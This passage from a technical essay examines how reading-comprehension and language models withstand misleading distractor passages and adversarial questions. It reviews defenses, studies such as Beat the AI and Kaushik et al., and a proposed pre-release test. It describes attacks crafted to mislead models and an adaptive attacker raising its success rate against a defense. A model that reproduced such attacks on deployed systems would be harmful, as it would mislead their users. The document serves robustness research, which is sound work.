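The detector hardly helped because there were no instructions for it to find. Voting did little better, since the model tended to make the same mistake each time. Paraphrasing and summarizing removed some of the misleading emphasis, but they also removed information the model needed.

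Salience Normalization, Zhou and colleagues' own defense, shuffles a document's sentences, strips its formatting, removes words that express certainty or doubt, and tones down phrases that strongly link two subjects. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense raised the success rate from 15.3% to 23.6% (from 22 to 34 of 144 questions), but the defense still blocked most attacks. Zhou and colleagues report an adaptive test only for their own defense, so the figures for paraphrasing and summarizing may overstate how well those defenses work.

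Shuffling and deleting words could cause more problems in ordinary reading comprehension. Shuffling can separate pronouns from the people they refer to, just as distractors in the middle of a passage can. Deleting "reportedly" can turn a rumor into a fact, which would strengthen distractors that present a wrong answer as only possible.

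## Testing the repair on ordinary questions and other domains

All the tests so far measure resistance to attack. A model that has learned to read more carefully should also do at least as well as before on questions not designed to mislead it and on kinds of text it never trained on, but one that has only learned to avoid certain sentences may do worse.

The training examples may also do little to improve the deployed model, because they come from the mistakes of a surrogate that is often weaker.

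### Learning from a weaker model's failures

The most useful evidence on both points comes from questions that people wrote. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a reading comprehension model would get wrong. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, typed a question, highlighted the answer and then saw the model's answer. If the overlap between the two answers scored above 40 F1, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again. Only questions the model got wrong went into the dataset.

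Bartolo and colleagues did this with three progressively stronger models, all trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (77.5 F1 on SQuAD), BERT-large (90.3) and RoBERTa-large (93.6). Workers wrote 12,000 questions against each model, 10,000 of them for training. The researchers then trained a new RoBERTa model on each training set, and another on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives F1, averaged over ten runs. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and DROP contains questions that often require comparing or counting.

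| Training questions | Test questions written against RoBERTa | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 22.1 | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 39.9 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written against BERT | 38.8 | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 41.0 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

On questions that RoBERTa had failed after SQuAD training, training on BiDAF's failures raised the score by 17.8 points, compared with 18.9 for training on RoBERTa's own. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers faced scored only 5.9 on these questions, but copies trained on the same data with other random seeds averaged 26.7. Retraining with a new seed would therefore produce much of the apparent recovery from 5.9, even without adversarial training.

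This experiment is the nearest evidence for learning from a surrogate's failures. BiDAF is an older and much weaker model with a different design, like an inexpensive, ready-made surrogate that a tester might choose. Nobody checked whether RoBERTa also failed BiDAF's questions, and a RoBERTa trained on all of SQuAD gave exactly the right answer to 48.9% of the test questions in that set. Around half of the training questions would therefore probably have failed the confirmation step, yet the set worked about as well as one made of RoBERTa's own failures. Questions that only the surrogate failed evidently didn't spoil the training data, although we can't tell from this experiment whether they helped.

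The repair loop is very different, though. The workers changed the question and left the passage alone, so there were no distractors. Their questions also made sense, and answering them took skills such as recognizing a paraphrase or combining two facts. A word search on a surrogate produces text like "theatre example land main", from which a model can learn much less about reading. A strong model therefore may not gain as much from a weak model's failures on such text.

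Training BiDAF on questions it had answered wrongly did not help it answer new questions of the same kind. It scored 11.6 on them, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary SQuAD questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. In Jia and Liang's experiment, however, a model of the same design recovered 87% of the score it had lost to AddSent. This contrast is what one would expect if BiDAF had learned a shortcut in that experiment, because questions from many different writers have no giveaway comparable to a last sentence about Jeff Dean.

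### The effect on ordinary questions

Training RoBERTa on questions that BiDAF got wrong lowered its score on SQuAD by 2.8 points and raised its score on Natural Questions by 4.1, which is a good result for data meant to be difficult. But both scores fell as the model that workers had to beat grew stronger. Training on questions that RoBERTa itself got wrong lowered its SQuAD score by 10.7 points. BERT's scores declined in the same way.

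Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stronger models push writers further from ordinary questions. In samples of 100 questions from each dataset, they found that the passage stated the answer almost in the question's own words for 57% of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Errors in the training data may also contribute. When other workers tried to answer the validation and test questions, no worker gave the writer's answer for 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those written against BERT and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions from the validation and test sets, but did not check the training questions this way.

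Adding the 10,000 adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, instead of training on them alone, removed the loss on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD without them and between 86.5 and 86.7 with them. On the questions written against RoBERTa, its score rose from 26.7 to 42.4 when the added questions were ones BiDAF had failed, and to 45.9 when they were ones RoBERTa had failed. In this more realistic setup, the weaker model's failures gave 82% of the improvement that RoBERTa's own failures gave.

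*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) later tested a similar model, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus all 30,000 adversarial training questions. Its score on the old questions written against RoBERTa doubled, from 26.4 to 53.1. The model also became harder for new writers to fool, but by much less than this gain suggested. They still beat it 17.6% of the time, down from 20.7%.

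A language model then wrote 314,811 more questions in a similar style. Six question-answering models checked the answers by vote, and RoBERTa trained on the resulting questions before the human-written ones. This added only 4.9 points on the old test questions but halved the new writers' success rate, to 8.8%. Automatically generated questions can therefore help a lot when they are meaningful and their answers are mostly correct.

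### A randomized comparison

SQuAD's writers worked years earlier and under different instructions, so they are an imperfect comparison group. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by assigning writers to three groups at random. One group tried to write questions that BERT would answer incorrectly, another did the same with the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions with no model. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and received the same base pay, with a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

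Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage on which someone had beaten BERT, the first set contains the successful questions, the second contains the same number drawn at random from all attempts to beat BERT, and the third contains the same number of ordinary questions. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, both alone and combined with the 23,100 questions from Natural Questions used to train the models that the question writers tried to beat.

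The table shows RoBERTa's F1 on two of the *Beat the AI* sets and its average F1 over 12 datasets, which include news stories, film plots, science textbooks and biomedical papers.

| Training questions | Written against RoBERTa | Written against BiDAF | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| All attempts | 31.6 | 63.4 | 55.6 |
| Successful attempts | 32.2 | 61.9 | 51.0 |
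| Original 23,100 | 25.0 | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Original and ordinary | 27.6 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Original and all attempts | 35.2 | 65.8 | 60.3 |
| Original and successful attempts | 36.4 | 65.1 | 55.8 |

Training on adversarial questions improved scores on other adversarial questions but usually lowered them elsewhere. Training RoBERTa on successful adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones lowered its score on 11 of the 12 datasets, by 11 to 12 points on five of them. The exception was DROP, whose questions also had to fool a model, BiDAF. BERT and ELECTRA mostly followed the same pattern, although their gains on adversarial questions were smaller and less consistent.

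Successful attempts were worse training data than a random sample of all attempts. Training on them gave no better scores on adversarial questions overall, and lowered scores on the 12 datasets by about 4.5 points more. One reason may be that the successes include more wrong answer labels, since a good model will seem to fail any question whose label is wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Another may be that successes cover a narrower range of questions. A set of 1,130 questions written with no model present had 148 "when" questions, while a set of the same size that beat BERT had only 50. Writers may have asked fewer of them because they noticed that BERT was good at dates.

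This is a reason for the repair loop to train on some valid attacks that the deployed model answered correctly, along with the confirmed failures. The correctly answered attacks may keep the model from learning to treat every passage as adversarial.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Beat the AI* reports strong generalization to ordinary questions, whereas Kaushik and colleagues report losses on most datasets. Some of the disagreement disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Both studies trained RoBERTa on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly, and tested it on versions of the same three datasets. The table shows the change in F1 compared with training on ordinary questions.

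| Test set | Bartolo and colleagues | Kaushik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −7.7 | −4.6 |
| Natural Questions | +0.8 | −5.1 |
| DROP | +13.2 | +7.9 |

Both studies found a loss on SQuAD and a large gain on DROP. Much of the difference in their conclusions comes from the choice of test sets, because the datasets with the worst losses, such as NewsQA and TextbookQA, appear only in the second study. The studies may disagree on Natural Questions because they used different comparison groups. Ordinary SQuAD questions repeat the passage's wording more than most real queries do, so they are easier to improve on than the ordinary questions of Kaushik and colleagues' third group.

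Results also conflict on whether it helps to add adversarial questions to an existing training set, and this conflict is harder to explain. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, adding 30,000 of them to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's average on six datasets from 60.9 to 64.2. Kaushik and colleagues tested on the same six datasets, among others, so different test sets can't explain why their average on those six fell from 61.9 to 57.4 when they added questions that had fooled a model to the original ones.

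The amount of ordinary data is one possible explanation. Adversarial questions made up 26% of the first mix and 33% of the second, and the first contained almost four times as many ordinary questions. The original training data probably matter as well, since a model whose training already suits the test has more performance to lose. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with web search results, the SQuAD-trained model's score rose from 20.8 to 25.5, while the score of the model trained on Natural Questions fell from 49.3 to 35.3. Even additional ordinary questions lowered the Natural Questions model's score to 45.2.

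The first study also had no control that added 30,000 ordinary questions. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, adding all attempts raised RoBERTa's average across 12 sets by about one point, but adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it by more than two. Without that comparison, the attempts would have seemed beneficial.

Both studies collected adversarial questions against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether many rounds of collection would work better. The model's task was to judge whether a statement follows from a passage. Workers wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, either with no model, against a fixed model, or against one that the researchers retrained after every round. The test set was about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote without a model.

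Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on statements written to fool the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, which is further evidence that examples written to fool one model can improve another. ALBERT reached 85.8% accuracy with this data, compared with 83.1% after training on ordinary statements.

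But all the statements, in training and in the test, were about the same ten passages. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups did only about as well as the original model, even after 20 rounds. Wallace and colleagues show that, over enough rounds, adversarial data can overcome its early disadvantage on familiar text, but their results give no reason to expect an improvement in other domains.

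### Language models trained on distracting passages

Recent experiments with language models are closer to the repair loop in that they alter the supplied text but not the question. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models only on Natural Questions, so the models' scores on other datasets show how far the repair carries over. The table gives the percentage of questions the 8-billion-parameter model answered correctly when one of the passages contained the answer.

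| Test questions | Other passages in the test | No fine-tuning | Trained on search results | Trained on distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search results | 60.1 | 66.9 | 61.1 |
| Natural Questions | Distracting | 47.9 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| PopQA | Search results | 66.0 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| PopQA | Distracting | 53.6 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA | Search results | 89.5 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
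| TriviaQA | Distracting | 80.4 | 83.1 | 86.1 |

Compared with training on ordinary search results, training on distracting passages raised scores by 2 to 3 points when the test passages were distracting and lowered them by 2 to 6 when they were not. Both the gain and the loss carried over to PopQA and TriviaQA, which the model had never trained on. Whether this training helps overall depends on how often users' documents contain strong distractors. If the gain and loss are both 3 points, for example, it helps only when more than half of the queries involve strong distractors.

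The model trained on distracting passages did better than the model with no fine-tuning in every row except TriviaQA with search results. Without the comparison group, an owner would probably release the fine-tuned model and not learn that ordinary search results would have been a better training set for ordinary use.

Fine-tuning can also do much wider damage. *Lost in the Noise* trained three models on a new collection of questions, some with distractors and some without, and tested them on 11 other datasets. Training them to reproduce the correct answers lowered the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several passages, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 46.5% to 22.9% when the prompt contained a distractor written to mislead it.

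The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. That is plausible, but the paper has no control model trained on the same questions without distractors, so the distractors may not be the cause. Fine-tuning a capable model on another collection's answers might alone have done similar damage.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of giving it answers to imitate, worked better. The most successful version gave one reward for a correct answer and another for quoting the useful part of the text. It raised the same Qwen model's MuSiQue score to 51.9% and improved the average in all nine combinations. Some of the reported gains look larger than they are because the paper averages scores with a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. One model's average with misleading distractors rose from 6.3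 to 25.6, but over half of that gain came from a tool-use test on which it improved from 0.8 to 7.2.

Rewarding the model for finding the right text seems sensible for reading comprehension, because a model can't earn that reward just by avoiding suspicious sentences. Most fine-tuning customers can't set such a reward, but Ding and colleagues found that more powerful models generalized better across datasets even when trained on randomly chosen documents.

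### The test to run before release

The owner should compare the repaired model with the original and with a control retrained on ordinary questions in place of the adversarial examples. Users would notice a drop in performance from the original, and the control shows whether the adversarial examples caused it. The owner should decide how large a drop is acceptable before seeing any scores.

The ordinary questions should come from users' logs if possible, and none should have appeared in training. Small losses take many questions to detect. If the repair breaks b answers and fixes f others, the net loss is b − f answers, and chance can easily produce a difference of about twice √(b + f). For example, if the repair breaks 45 answers and fixes 35 out of 1,000, the net loss is one percentage point, but √80 is about 9, so the difference of 10 answers could well be chance. At the same rates, 5,000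 questions would give 225 broken answers and 175 fixed ones. That difference of 50 is two and a half times √400, which is fairly strong evidence of a real loss.

**Unanswerable questions.** A repaired model might decline too often because it ignores the sentence containing the answer, or too rarely because it has learned to answer from memory. The owner should measure how often the model answers when it should decline and how often it declines when the passage contains the answer. The owner can make difficult cases by deleting the answer from a passage and keeping the distractor. If the passage about Super Bowl XXXIII no longer mentions John Elway but still contains the sentence about Jeff Dean, the model should decline. This part of the test doesn't apply to models that always return a span.

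**Other domains.** The owner should include every kind of document that users are likely to supply, plus at least one unlike anything in the training data, and report each score separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. In the 2021 experiment with generated questions, RoBERTa's average on the six datasets rose slightly, from 66.3 to 66.9, when 1.5 million more questions from other Wikipedia passages were added, but its TriviaQA score fell from 70.2 to 65.5.

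**Answers in the last sentence.** Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF lost only 0.7 F1 on ordinary questions, even though it seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage. This fault may barely change the overall score because most answers are elsewhere. If 10% of questions have their answer in the last sentence and the model loses 15 points on those, the overall score falls by only 1.5 points. The owner should score these questions separately, and do the same for questions where the sentence containing the answer closely repeats the question.

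If the repaired model fails one of these tests and the control passes, the owner can first try adding more ordinary data to the training mix, which removed the loss on SQuAD for Bartolo and colleagues. If the model fails on answers in a passage's last sentence, it needs more training passages with answers there. The owner then needs new passages for the retest, because the old ones were used to choose the fix.
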